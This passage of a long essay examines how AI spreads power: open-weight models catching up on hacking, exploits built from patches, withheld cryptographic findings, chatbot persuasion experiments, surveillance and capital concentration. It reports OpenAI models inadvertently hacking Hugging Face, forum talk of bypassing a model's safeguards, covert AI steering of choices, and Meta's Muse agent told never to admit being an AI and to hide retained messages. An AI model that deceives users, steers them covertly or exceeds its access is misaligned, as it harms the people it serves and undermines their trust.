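Some suppliers used the time well. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mythos Preview helped Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, find and fix 271 flaws for a single release, 180 of which Mozilla rated as high severity. Mozilla shipped 423 security fixes in April 2026, up from 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* also credits its engineers' improved methods of steering AI models and filtering out false alarms. A company with the same access but less skilled staff would probably have fixed fewer flaws.

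### How quickly others caught up

In June the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model. The US government was then still debating how Anthropic should release the successors to Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). Within days, hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get around GLM-5.2's safeguards, a security consultant said in Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026).

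In July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, published its first estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind the best closed models in hacking ability. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks, with difficulty ranging from technically minded novice to expert. GLM-5.2 did about as well on these tasks as the best closed models from four months earlier.

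The higher figure comes from simulated networks, which test whether a model can carry out a long attack by itself. One imitates a company network with about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete its 32 steps. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. AISI puts less weight on this result because it has only a few such networks. The networks also have no active defenders, so success doesn't prove that a model could break into a well-guarded company.

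AISI found that the open-weight models' safeguards hardly hindered its tests. One attempt to attack the simulated company cost about $85 with the comparable closed model and $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2. But AISI warned that it could not use its estimate to predict when open-weight models would match the unusually large jump that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had made in April.

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. It had trained the model to find flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The results were uneven. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* gives these scores against Anthropic's Mythos 5:

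| Test | GLM-5.3 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Finding known flaws | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| Building attacks | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| Attack-building tasks completed in six hours | 130 | 247 |

GLM-5.3 had therefore caught up at finding flaws but not at exploiting them, which was where Mythos Preview had stood out most.

Z.ai at first gave the model only to selected security partners, much as Anthropic had done, and listed 2,436 flaws it had found in 269 open-source projects. But after two weeks of safety evaluation, it released the weights to everyone, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Two weeks is long enough to fix some flaws, but too short for most users to install the fixes.

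Epoch AI's October estimate of a six-to-seven-month lag in hacking ability was for GLM-5.3, which was released in August. Six to seven months before that release was January or February, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. By that estimate, no open-weight model had matched Mythos Preview's overall hacking ability six months after the announcement.

On 1 September OpenAI announced that its new Astra model had reached a "critical" level of hacking ability. It planned to release the model broadly but at first limit its strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). In October Anthropic opened its own programme to more security professionals, with three levels of access.

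Restricting a capability to a few companies doesn't prevent those companies from causing harm with it. In July, OpenAI's models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. OpenAI later said it could have reacted sooner to prevent this (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

### Was the delay long enough?

Publishing a fix can help attackers by showing them where the flaw was, which puts anyone who hasn't installed the fix in more danger. Turning a fix into an attack used to take scarce expertise, which gave people some time to update. Anthropic tested whether AI had removed this delay by giving Mythos Preview recent fixes for Firefox and Windows. The model built 8 working attacks from 18 Firefox fixes and 8 from 21 Windows fixes. The slowest of the Windows attacks took under six hours, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026).

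By October an open-weight model could do some of this too. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn fixes into working attacks for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Mozilla had already published these fixes in Firefox's public code but had not yet sent them to users. Even someone who installs every update immediately would be exposed during that interval, and only Mozilla can shorten it.

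Most organisations take much longer than that. Suppose a hospital needs 60 days to install a fix. If attackers need 30 days to turn the fix into an attack, the hospital is exposed for 30 days. If they need only one day, it is exposed for 59. To get back to 30 days of exposure, it would have to install fixes in 31 days, about twice as fast.

Patching quickly is hard even for large firms. Axios notes that technical staff often have to test a fix first in case it crashes other systems, and that many fixes require downtime. A bank can schedule downtime for a quiet night, but a hospital or a water plant has fewer safe times to shut systems down. The surge in discoveries makes this worse because each extra fix also needs testing. The title of one account of Glasswing's first weeks, *AI now finds software vulnerabilities faster than they get patched*, describes the problem.

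Real attackers already exploit some flaws within a day of disclosure. Digital Today reports that they took 20 hours to exploit a flaw in one programming tool and less than ten to exploit a flaw in another.

In late August, more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, warned in an open letter that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) mentions hospitals and water treatment plants as likely targets. Several signatories sell security products or the AI that powers them, so they have an interest in alarming people. The letter also doesn't measure how quickly hospitals, schools or utilities install fixes. But more than four months after Glasswing began, the companies that knew most about the model's abilities still thought that essential services were unprepared.

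The delay was probably long enough to help Firefox and other well-staffed software projects a lot, but it was almost certainly too short for organisations with old systems and few technical staff. Another six months would help those organisations only if somebody used the time to replace or patch their systems.

### Discoveries kept secret

A company that wants to sell a model has to let customers use it, and any software flaw the model finds eventually becomes public because the fix reveals it. A mathematical discovery about encryption can stay secret for longer, because its discoverers can protect people by persuading them to switch to a different method without explaining exactly what is wrong with the old one.

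Anthropic has published some discoveries of this kind. In July, its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described improved attacks on a proposed method for digital signatures and on a weakened version of a common cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use. On 30 November the company published a theoretical attack on some of the new encryption designed to withstand quantum computers, after showing it to outside cryptographers and the US government. The attack would need a quantum computer far more powerful than any that exists.

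The companies withheld the details of other, more serious findings. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had reported the weaknesses to the US government and restricted access to the details, and they are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the post-quantum standards, the encryption methods that the US government has approved for resisting quantum computers.

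VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA they were making unexpectedly fast progress toward breaking encryption. This stayed secret for months. The companies had not broken the encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough compute. The Trump administration asked them to pause this work, partly because intelligence officials feared that China might steal it. It is unclear whether all of them paused. VandeHei also reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several AI models, and he compares the NSA's hidden scrutiny of unreleased models to "a secret regulatory regime".

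The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research. She argues in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a handful of laboratories, and that a pause would leave adversaries free to make the same discoveries. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her argument doesn't depend on that interest. The joint statement also supports her argument, because if two companies separately found weaknesses within months, a third with similar models probably could too.

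This argument has a limit, because few organisations have similar models and a pause might keep the findings from thieves for a while. But the companies can't undo the disclosure that the weaknesses exist. Other researchers can also learn from the public statements that some current methods have weaknesses the new standards don't share, which narrows their search. Saying nothing would have revealed less, but few people would then have had a reason to hurry.

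Partial disclosure also caused confusion. On 2 December the NSA called for faster upgrades, but in a separate statement it and two other US cybersecurity offices said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes cybersecurity experts struggling to work out how serious the problem was while the prices of bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies plunged.

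Upgrading takes years. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that a presidential order from June set deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for the US government's most important systems and 2035 for the rest. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to finish upgrading their own systems in the first half of 2027, which suggests they think the government's timetable is much too slow. If open-weight models could repeat the discoveries after seven months, attackers would also have them in 2027. The delay may be longer, because the seven-month lag comes from hacking tests, which are a poor guide to mathematical research, and because the companies used models that nobody else has.

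Upgrades also can't protect messages that somebody has already copied. The NSA warns that adversaries are collecting encrypted information now to read later.

A government that secretly knew how to break widely used encryption could also read its rivals' and critics' messages for as long as they trusted that encryption. The NSA protects American systems but also breaks codes, so it has a reason to want some weaknesses to last. In this case it urged people to upgrade, but outsiders can't tell whether it has kept other weaknesses secret.

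### Applying the six tests

| Test | AI hacking tools | The withheld cryptographic findings |
|---|---|---|
| Rare physical input | Few chips for one attack, many to search all major software | Possibly a great deal of compute |
| Detectable production | No | No |
| Fall in cost | Fast | Unknown |
| Copying | Almost free once the weights are public | Almost free once somebody leaks the method |
| Hands-on skill | AI replaces more and more of it | Very high without a frontier model |
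| Scale or reach | One attack can work on every machine that lacks the fix | One broken method exposes everyone who uses it |

Hacking ability is very likely to spread, after a delay of roughly half a year. The cryptographic findings may stay with a few owners for longer, mainly because reproducing them seems to require a model that only a few companies have, but a single leak could end that secrecy.

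The spread of cyberattack tools is less frightening than the spread of biological ones, because software fixes are much easier to distribute than vaccines. Even if these tools spread, some people would still be more capable than others. A criminal with GLM-5.3 can attack machines where a known fix hasn't been installed, whereas the owner of a stronger private model and far more chips can search for flaws nobody else has found, and choose whether to report or use them.

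## Control over what people believe and choose

One person with a pathogen or a hacking tool can do great damage, but influencing people requires their attention as well as a capable tool. Someone without an audience would gain little from a highly persuasive model, while a company whose assistant answers a billion people's questions could influence many of them with a fairly ordinary one.

### What "mind control" could mean

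People use this phrase for at least five things, which work differently and leave different ways to resist.

| Sense | Definition | How someone could resist |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion by argument | Changing a person's mind by giving reasons they can examine | Reject the reasons |
| Covert manipulation | Changing a belief or choice through deception or steering that the person doesn't notice | Discover it |
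| Dependence on a trusted assistant | Shaping what a person believes and does because they let an assistant inform them or act for them without checking | Check, or switch to another assistant |
| Censorship joined with surveillance | Limiting what people can learn and say, and watching them so that they are afraid to try | Evade the controls, at some risk |
| Direct intervention in the brain | Changing thoughts, moods or movements by physically acting on the brain | Refuse the device or have it removed |

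One way to tell control from influence is to ask whether the influencer could have produced the opposite result just as easily. A doctor can talk a patient into taking an antibiotic, but would find it much harder to talk them into taking poison, because the patient can read the label or ask a pharmacist. A ruler who owns every newspaper and broadcaster might convince people of either of two opposite stories about a war. It also matters whether people can find out what is happening and go elsewhere.

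It is sometimes hard to say whether persuasion counts as control. Binder (2026) argues in *Persuasion as Market Making* that AI could become superhumanly persuasive using only honest means, by finding actions that benefit both sides and showing people the evidence. Suppose an AI assistant compares ten equally good insurance policies and recommends the one that pays the assistant's owner a commission. Every reason it gives is true, and the customer loses nothing. If ten million customers follow the same advice, the owner has decided which insurer grows and which goes bankrupt, even though it would be odd to say that the owner controls any one customer.

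Or suppose an assistant reports only one politician's failures, all of them real. Someone who also reads newspapers will probably notice the slant, but someone who gets all their news from the assistant has no way to, so the same answers come much closer to controlling what that person believes.

Delegation is even harder to distinguish from control. A person who lets an assistant do the shopping gives up some choices willingly, as people do when they hire an accountant. Delegation becomes control when the assistant serves someone else in ways the person would object to if they knew, as an assistant with a secret loyalty would.

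### What makes a chatbot persuasive

Most of the evidence is about persuasion by argument. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 76,977 British adults each talked with one of 19 AI models. The model argued for a position on one of 707 political issues, in conversations that averaged nine minutes. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and afterwards, and the researchers compared their final ratings with those of people who had no persuasive conversation.

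The researchers tried eight strategies. The most effective, giving lots of facts and evidence, moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when they just told the model to be as persuasive as it could. Appealing to the listener's moral values did worse than that basic instruction. Tailoring the argument to the listener added less than half a point on average. This is surprising, because many people have feared targeted persuasion since the scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that used Facebook data in political campaigns.

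Larger models were somewhat more persuasive, with ten times the compute adding about 1.6 points. How developers trained a model after its initial training mattered more. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, thought to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points.

The researchers also built a second model to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn the chatbot generated at least 12 replies, and the second model picked the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the persuasive effect of a small open-weight model, Llama 3.1-8B, from about 6 points to about 9, at least as high as that of a version of GPT-4o, a much larger model. A small group could therefore have a highly persuasive chatbot without owning a frontier model. But the gain depended on GPT-4o, because the researchers made the second model by training a version of GPT-4o on more than 56,000 conversations.

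The more persuasive models and strategies tended to be less accurate. Across all the experiments, 81 per cent of the models' claims were accurate. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other strategies. They estimated that combining the most persuasive choices would move opinions by 15.9 points, and that about 30 per cent of the claims would be inaccurate.

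Telling a model to invent information made it no more persuasive, so false claims did not seem to be what persuaded people. The false claims probably appeared because a model pushed to produce many facts runs short of true ones.

### AI against debate champions and fundraisers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders. Participants chatted by text about one of ten British policies without knowing whether a human or an AI was replying. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had three weeks to prepare, and could win up to £1,000.

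| Persuader | Average shift in opinion, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in an online persuasion contest | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| 43 of the debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | About 13 |

In coaching, debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place, but this did not help them significantly.

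The gap closed when the researchers held the AI to human speed and length. Debaters took a minute and a half to write a message of about 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. Under the limits, the AI did no better than the coached debaters, and the number of checkable claims in a conversation fell from about 37 to 12. The AI's advantage seems to come mostly from how much it can say, not from any secret knowledge of psychology.

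The researchers then tested whether AI could get people to act. They recruited 18 canvassers from a British firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity Save the Children. After a conversation, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. The canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence compared with a chat about a neutral subject, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. The money was real, but it was a small sum that participants had only just received.

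Most of the effect on opinions had faded when the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

In these experiments, researchers paid people to have a political conversation. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested what happens when a chatbot slips political arguments into ordinary use. Velez and his colleagues built an assistant with web search, voice and other common features, and 3,160 registered voters in three American states used it for four weeks to get accustomed to it.

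For the next eight weeks, some participants had a version of the assistant with secret instructions to argue against their view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It raised the subject only when there was a natural opening. The others had the ordinary assistant, and at the end some of them had one conversation with a chatbot that argued openly against their view.

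If opinions on the policy are counted as votes, the eight weeks of covert argument moved the result by 1 percentage point, and the single open conversation moved it by 21. The second figure looks large partly because someone who went from neutral to mild support counted as a new yes vote. An average change of half a point on a five-point scale therefore produced a 21-percentage-point swing.

The covert version mentioned basic income in only 3.4 per cent of conversations, and 40 per cent of participants never saw a mention. The mentions were passing remarks in chats about topics such as household bills, while the open conversation was a sustained argument. Even participants who saw a mention shifted their views only about a fifth as far as people who had the open conversation.

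This is reassuring, but the margin of error on the 1-point result runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points, and a shift of 3.7 points would decide many elections. The researchers also only changed the assistant's instructions. A company could train its model specifically to persuade and keep going for years.

### Why persuasive AI doesn't yet amount to control

Chatbots meet part of the test for control because they can move people in either direction. Velez and colleagues' open conversations shifted the views of both supporters and opponents of basic income. But the effect was limited. In the contest with debaters, only 48 per cent of people who had opposed a policy supported it after talking to the AI, even though nobody argued the other side. Participants could also end the conversation after two exchanges.

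Opinions about candidates seem harder to change than opinions about policies. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions* describes an experiment in which a six-minute chat moved American voters' support by nearly four points out of 100. That is more than a typical campaign advertisement does, but most voters hear from both campaigns.

Getting people's attention also costs money. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, distinguish receiving a message from accepting it. According to Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, they estimate that persuading one voter with AI costs $48 to $75, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 by traditional methods. Cheaper AI can't lower that cost much further if most of it goes to finding people who will listen.

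Campaigns experimented with AI text messages before the November 2026 US elections, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that if AI were superhumanly persuasive outside experiments, we should see its effects by now, and that there is no evidence of them. This argument applies more strongly to open campaigning than to covert influence, because a successful covert campaign would leave little evidence.

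Experiments on argument may also miss the abilities that matter most. A ten-minute debate with a stranger doesn't measure the ability to build relationships, capture attention or make some subjects unpleasant to think about, all of which Linch (2026) counts as forms of persuasion in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*.

### Choices may be easier to steer than opinions

In the most worrying experiment, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026, *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*) asked 2,012 people to choose an e-book using either a search engine or an AI assistant. The researchers had secretly picked a fifth of the books at random to promote. With the search engine, 22.4 per cent of people chose a promoted book, close to what chance would produce. When the AI assistant tried to persuade them, 61.2 per cent did.

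Most people did not notice the steering. Labelling the books as sponsored made no significant difference. When the researchers told the AI to hide its intent, fewer than 10 per cent detected it.

The contrast with the basic income experiment makes sense because someone asking for a book wants a recommendation, which gives the assistant a chance to influence the choice in every conversation. Most people also care less about which of several novels they read than about government policy, and a reader who never sees the alternatives has no reason to suspect anything. An assistant that handles a person's shopping, travel and news would have such chances all day.

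### Who owns the audience

Many people can get a persuasive model. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) found that seven models from four companies were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. By the earlier tests of how weapons spread, persuasive skill is easy to copy, but its effect depends heavily on how many people it reaches, and a few companies own most of the means of reaching them.

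Personal agents, which are AI assistants that act on a user's behalf without waiting for each instruction, give these companies new ways to learn about people and influence them. Meta launched one called Muse in September 2026. It can read a user's email and Instagram, shop for groceries and cancel subscriptions. Time's *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (2026) examined Muse's internal instructions and found that the agent keeps files on its 4 million users and the people they mention, and updates them every hour. The files cover friendships, disputes and users' unstated goals. They also record which prompts work on each person, and one example in the instructions describes a user who responds best to short nudges after 10 p.m.

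The instructions tell Muse to strengthen its relationship with the user. In voice conversations, it must never call itself an AI. When a user asks it to forget something, it must not mention that the original message may still be visible in the chat.

Meta did not dispute these findings. It says that users decide how much access Muse gets and can read and export its files, and that Meta does not share the data with its advertising system. It also plans to offer encryption that would keep even Meta from reading the files. These protections are meaningful, though few people will read their assistant's files.

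It isn't clear how much such data helps with persuasion. Personalisation added very little in the 2025 experiments, but those used facts such as age, party and initial opinion. A record of what has changed a particular person's behaviour could be much more useful.

OpenAI's agents, called Dots, became available to ChatGPT Plus subscribers worldwide on 2 December. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes them as finding ways to help before the user asks, for example by watching for flats to rent. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that Dots can sign in to websites and that American subscribers can let ChatGPT complete purchases if they approve each one. Approval prevents many mistakes, but a user who sees one suggested flat can only accept or refuse it, and doesn't learn which flats the agent left out.

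Default settings add to the owner's influence. Five weeks into the covert experiment, only a third of the targeted participants had seen basic income mentioned. Velez and colleagues then added an economics story to everyone's daily digest and suggested economic topics on the home page, and the share rose to 60 per cent within three weeks. Outside an experiment, only the company that runs an assistant can make a change like this. The change did not make the covert arguments strong, but it shows how an owner can create opportunities to persuade people that an outside campaigner has to pay for.

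The owner may also profit from steering people. Meta's chief executive has said the company plans to fund Muse by taking a share of transactions, according to *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026). That gives Meta a reason to want users to buy more, and possibly to favour sellers who pay a larger share, but it isn't evidence that Muse steers users in these ways.

An owner could gain political influence even if every campaign had the same model. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) point out that a company can decide which positions its models will argue for, so power could go to the suppliers of persuasive AI instead of its users.

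### What limits the owners

Competition helps if people can leave an assistant they distrust. Colville (2026), in *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent*, says that all the major AI companies have released personal agents since mid-2026, so people have a choice. He worries that this choice won't last, because companies such as Google and Microsoft can build their agents into products that people already use. People who switch assistants also lose what the old one has learned, unless they can take the files that store it with them.

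Crude manipulation is easy to spot. In May 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok inserted claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments, and the press soon ridiculed it. In the basic income experiment, participants noticed even the restrained covert version of the assistant. They rated it slightly more biased than the ordinary assistant and were slightly less willing to keep using it.

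Outsiders can also test a public chatbot by regularly sending it the same questions and checking whether its answers change. This will be harder with personal agents, because each agent's answers depend on its private memory of its user.

AI can also help people correct false beliefs. Across nine trials that Velez and colleagues cite, conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 standard deviations, a larger effect than the open conversation in their own study had on views about basic income. Someone could also ask one company's assistant to check another's claims. People may need this help, because participants in the contest with debaters were almost completely unable to tell which persuaders made false claims.

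Distrust of AI offers only limited protection against AI-generated political messages. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026) describes how people in the United States and Britain penalise campaigns that use AI. But in an experiment with over 1,500 Americans, labelling a message as AI-generated did not make it less persuasive, even though most participants believed the label (Hedrih, 2026, *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing*).

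Since February 2025, the European Union has banned AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. Manipulating people into buying a slightly worse insurance policy probably would not count as significant harm, even if millions of people bought it.

### Censorship and surveillance

A government can control people without persuading them. If everyone who dislikes a ruler is afraid to say so, each may think the others are loyal, and nobody acts.

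Until recently this took a great deal of labour. In 1989 East Germany's secret police had about 91,000 full-time staff, roughly one for every 180 people in the country, as well as a huge network of informers. Suppose a country's people send two billion messages a day. The government would need two million people to read them all if each person could read a thousand a day. An AI model could do the same work for $20,000 a day if reading each message cost a thousandth of a cent.

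AI also makes more selective censorship possible. The political scientists Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts found in 2013 that Chinese censors left up much criticism of the government but removed posts that might bring people together to act. A language model can often make that distinction, which a list of banned words can't do well.

Facial recognition already seems to help the Chinese authorities limit unrest. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), the economist Martin Beraja and colleagues found that local governments bought more of it after unrest, and that these purchases reduced later unrest. The study can't show whether people became more content or more afraid, but the difference may not matter to a government that mainly wants to prevent protests.

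Censorship can work even when people could get around it, because they may not look for the censored information. The economists Yuyu Chen and David Yang gave university students in Beijing free tools for reaching the uncensored internet. Access alone did not lead them to read politically sensitive news. When the researchers temporarily encouraged them to read it, many kept doing so afterwards, and their knowledge and political attitudes changed substantially.

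AI assistants could make this problem worse. Users can see when a website is blocked, but an answer that leaves something out looks complete. Chinese rules from 2023 require public AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and DeepSeek's chatbot refused to discuss the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square.

Open weights offer a partial remedy. In 2025 the American company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek's R1 model to answer such questions and released the new weights. People under a repressive government would still need to get the file, run it and avoid punishment for having it. Even if a dissident used the same model as a ministry, only the ministry would have police and the power to order telephone companies to hand over everyone's messages.

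AI may also help governments control people by spreading doubt. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports that conversations with AI made people less confident in their political views for up to 21 days, but that the AI failed when it tried to make them more confident. A government may not need people to believe its claims if doubt about everything else keeps them from opposing it.

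### Direct intervention in the brain

Current brain devices can read some signals and change some symptoms, but none can implant a chosen belief. In January 2024 Neuralink, which Elon Musk co-founded, put its first implant in a human, a paralysed patient who could then move a computer cursor by thought. Its competitor Synchron reaches the brain through a blood vessel to avoid opening the skull. In 2023 Stanford researchers used implants to turn a paralysed woman's attempts to speak into text at 62 words a minute, with about a quarter of the words wrong.

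Reading thoughts from outside the skull is much harder. Also in 2023, researchers at the University of Texas used a brain scanner and a language model to recover the gist of stories people were hearing. Each person first had to spend about 16 hours in the scanner and could defeat the method by thinking about something else.

Doctors have long used brain implants to reduce the tremors of Parkinson's disease. These deep brain stimulators, made by companies such as Medtronic, Abbott and Boston Scientific, change brain activity with electrical pulses. They sometimes alter mood or make patients more impulsive, so they can affect what someone wants, but they don't let a doctor choose what the patient will do. They also require surgery, which makes them a poor way to influence a large population.

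Headsets that record brain signals through the scalp could spread more easily than implants. They reveal much less, but their makers can collect data from many people. Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity, and in 2023 its Supreme Court ordered the headset maker Emotiv to delete a former senator's data. Colorado and California extended their privacy laws to brain data in 2024. UNESCO's member states adopted ethical standards for neurotechnology in November 2025, but these are not legally binding.

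## Who owns the wealth when machines replace labour

Most people live on wages and own little that earns them money. They share in their country's prosperity mainly because employers need their work. If AI systems and robots could do that work more cheaply, the income would go to whoever owned the machines, even if everyone else had free use of an excellent AI assistant.

### How income moves from workers to owners

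Economists divide a country's income roughly into labour income, meaning pay and benefits, and capital income, such as profits, interest and rent. Wages reach most households, and nobody can work more than 24 hours a day, but there is no similar limit on how many shares one person can own. According to *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel, 2025), the wealthiest 1 per cent of American households owned 54 per cent of households' publicly traded shares in 2023, the next 9 per cent owned 39 per cent, the next 40 per cent owned 6 per cent, and the poorer half owned 1 per cent. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own.

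Suppose an insurer pays 1,000 clerks $50,000 each, then replaces them with AI that costs $5 million a year. The AI provider gets $5 million of the old $50 million wage bill, and the insurer's owners keep the other $45 million unless competitors force them to cut premiums. The clerks may find other jobs, as most displaced workers have done in the past. Labour's share of national income falls permanently only if machines can also do those jobs for less than a person would accept.

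To see how this could affect a whole country, imagine 100 people with a total income of $10 million. Everyone earns the same wage, and capital income follows the distribution of shares above. The table compares a labour share of 50 per cent with one of 10 per cent.

| Group | Income each, labour share 50% | Income each, labour share 10% | The same, if total income is also five times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
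| Poorer 50 people | $51,000 | $11,800 | $59,000 |
| Next 40 | $57,500 | $23,500 | $117,500 |
| Next 9 | $267,000 | $400,000 | $2 million |
| Richest person | $2.75 million | $4.87 million | $24.4 million |

With no growth, people in the poorer half lose more than three-quarters of their income. Total income would have to grow about 4.3-fold to restore what they lost. By then the richest person would have about 410 times as much as they do, compared with 54 times before.

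The example ignores taxes and benefits, and it overstates how concentrated capital is, because many people who own no shares own a home. But Trammell and Patel think an ordinary house would gain little value from automation, since it isn't used to make computers, robots or energy. They expect the biggest gains in young AI companies, which most people can't invest in. Private firms held 8 per cent of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19 per cent now.

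### The assumption that decides the argument

Trammell, an economist at Stanford University, and Patel, who hosts a podcast, start from the French economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that without strong redistribution, inequality tends to keep growing, because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past, because a worker with two hands gets little use from a third hammer. When the rich bought more equipment, the return on it fell and workers became more valuable. If robots can use the extra hammers, the return no longer falls in this way and workers no longer become more valuable.

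The technical term for what changes is the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily businesses can use capital in place of labour. In a standard model with fixed technology,

capital income ÷ labour income = *c* × (*K* ÷ *L*)^((σ − 1) ÷ σ)

where *K* is the amount of capital, *L* the amount of labour and *c* a constant. If σ is below 1, the exponent is negative, so accumulating capital raises labour's share. If σ is above 1, accumulating capital lowers it. Suppose the two incomes start out equal and capital per worker grows 81-fold. With σ at 0.5, labour's share rises from 50 to about 99 per cent. With σ at 2, it falls to 10 per cent.

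In the second case total output grows 25-fold, so the average wage still rises fivefold. A collapsing labour share doesn't have to make workers poorer. Trammell and Patel accept this and say that wages might even be very high after full automation, but their claim is about who owns nearly everything.

The historical evidence favours a low σ. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital is not a close substitute for labour in the American economy. They don't dispute this, because those studies measured machines that needed people to run them. Their prediction requires only that every job has a machine-made alternative that buyers find reasonably close. If people instead insist on human nurses and teachers while everything else becomes cheap, a growing part of their spending could go to human work, and labour's share might rise. Data on earlier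 machines can't settle which of these will happen.

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) separates the claim that labour's share of income will go to zero from the claim that a progressive global tax on capital would then be essentially the only way to prevent extreme inequality. He complains that the debate mixes these claims together with questions about how fast equipment wears out, who really pays a tax and whether countries can cooperate.

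A labour share of zero would not by itself make inequality grow forever. Trammell and Patel calculate that inequality would level off if everyone saved at the same rate, earned the same return and paid the same tax rate. But it might level off at 0.95 on the Gini scale, where 0 means that everyone has the same income and 1 means that one person has it all. Even this milder outcome would be far above the highest figure on record for any country, which is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. Inequality would be worse still if the rich kept saving more and finding better investments.

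In *Dos Capital*, Zvi Mowshowitz objects that economists' arguments about AI often rest on unstated assumptions, some of them absurd. One assumption here is that today's owners will keep their property. In a comment on the essay, someone who worked on a paper about "gradual disempowerment" predicts that AI systems will end up owning the capital because they will understand new kinds of investment better than people do. If so, the heirs of today's billionaires would lose out along with everyone else.

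Economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh have simulated how wages change on the way to full automation. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) cites simulations in which wages rise at first, then collapse before machines can do every task. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) cites another of their scenarios, in which automation advances quickly and then stalls, and wages fall sharply but later recover. The outcome depends on which of two effects is stronger. Each newly automated task leaves more people competing for the remaining ones, while each new machine makes those people more productive. Rising wages today would therefore be poor evidence that wages will keep rising.

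Poor countries may have the most to lose. For about 75 years they have on average grown faster than rich ones, largely by importing equipment for workers who had little of it. Korinek and the economist Joseph Stiglitz pointed out that this way of catching up ends if machines no longer need workers. Natural resources would make up for little of the loss, since they earn only about 5 per cent of the world's income and foreigners own much of the resources in poor countries.

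### What the figures show so far

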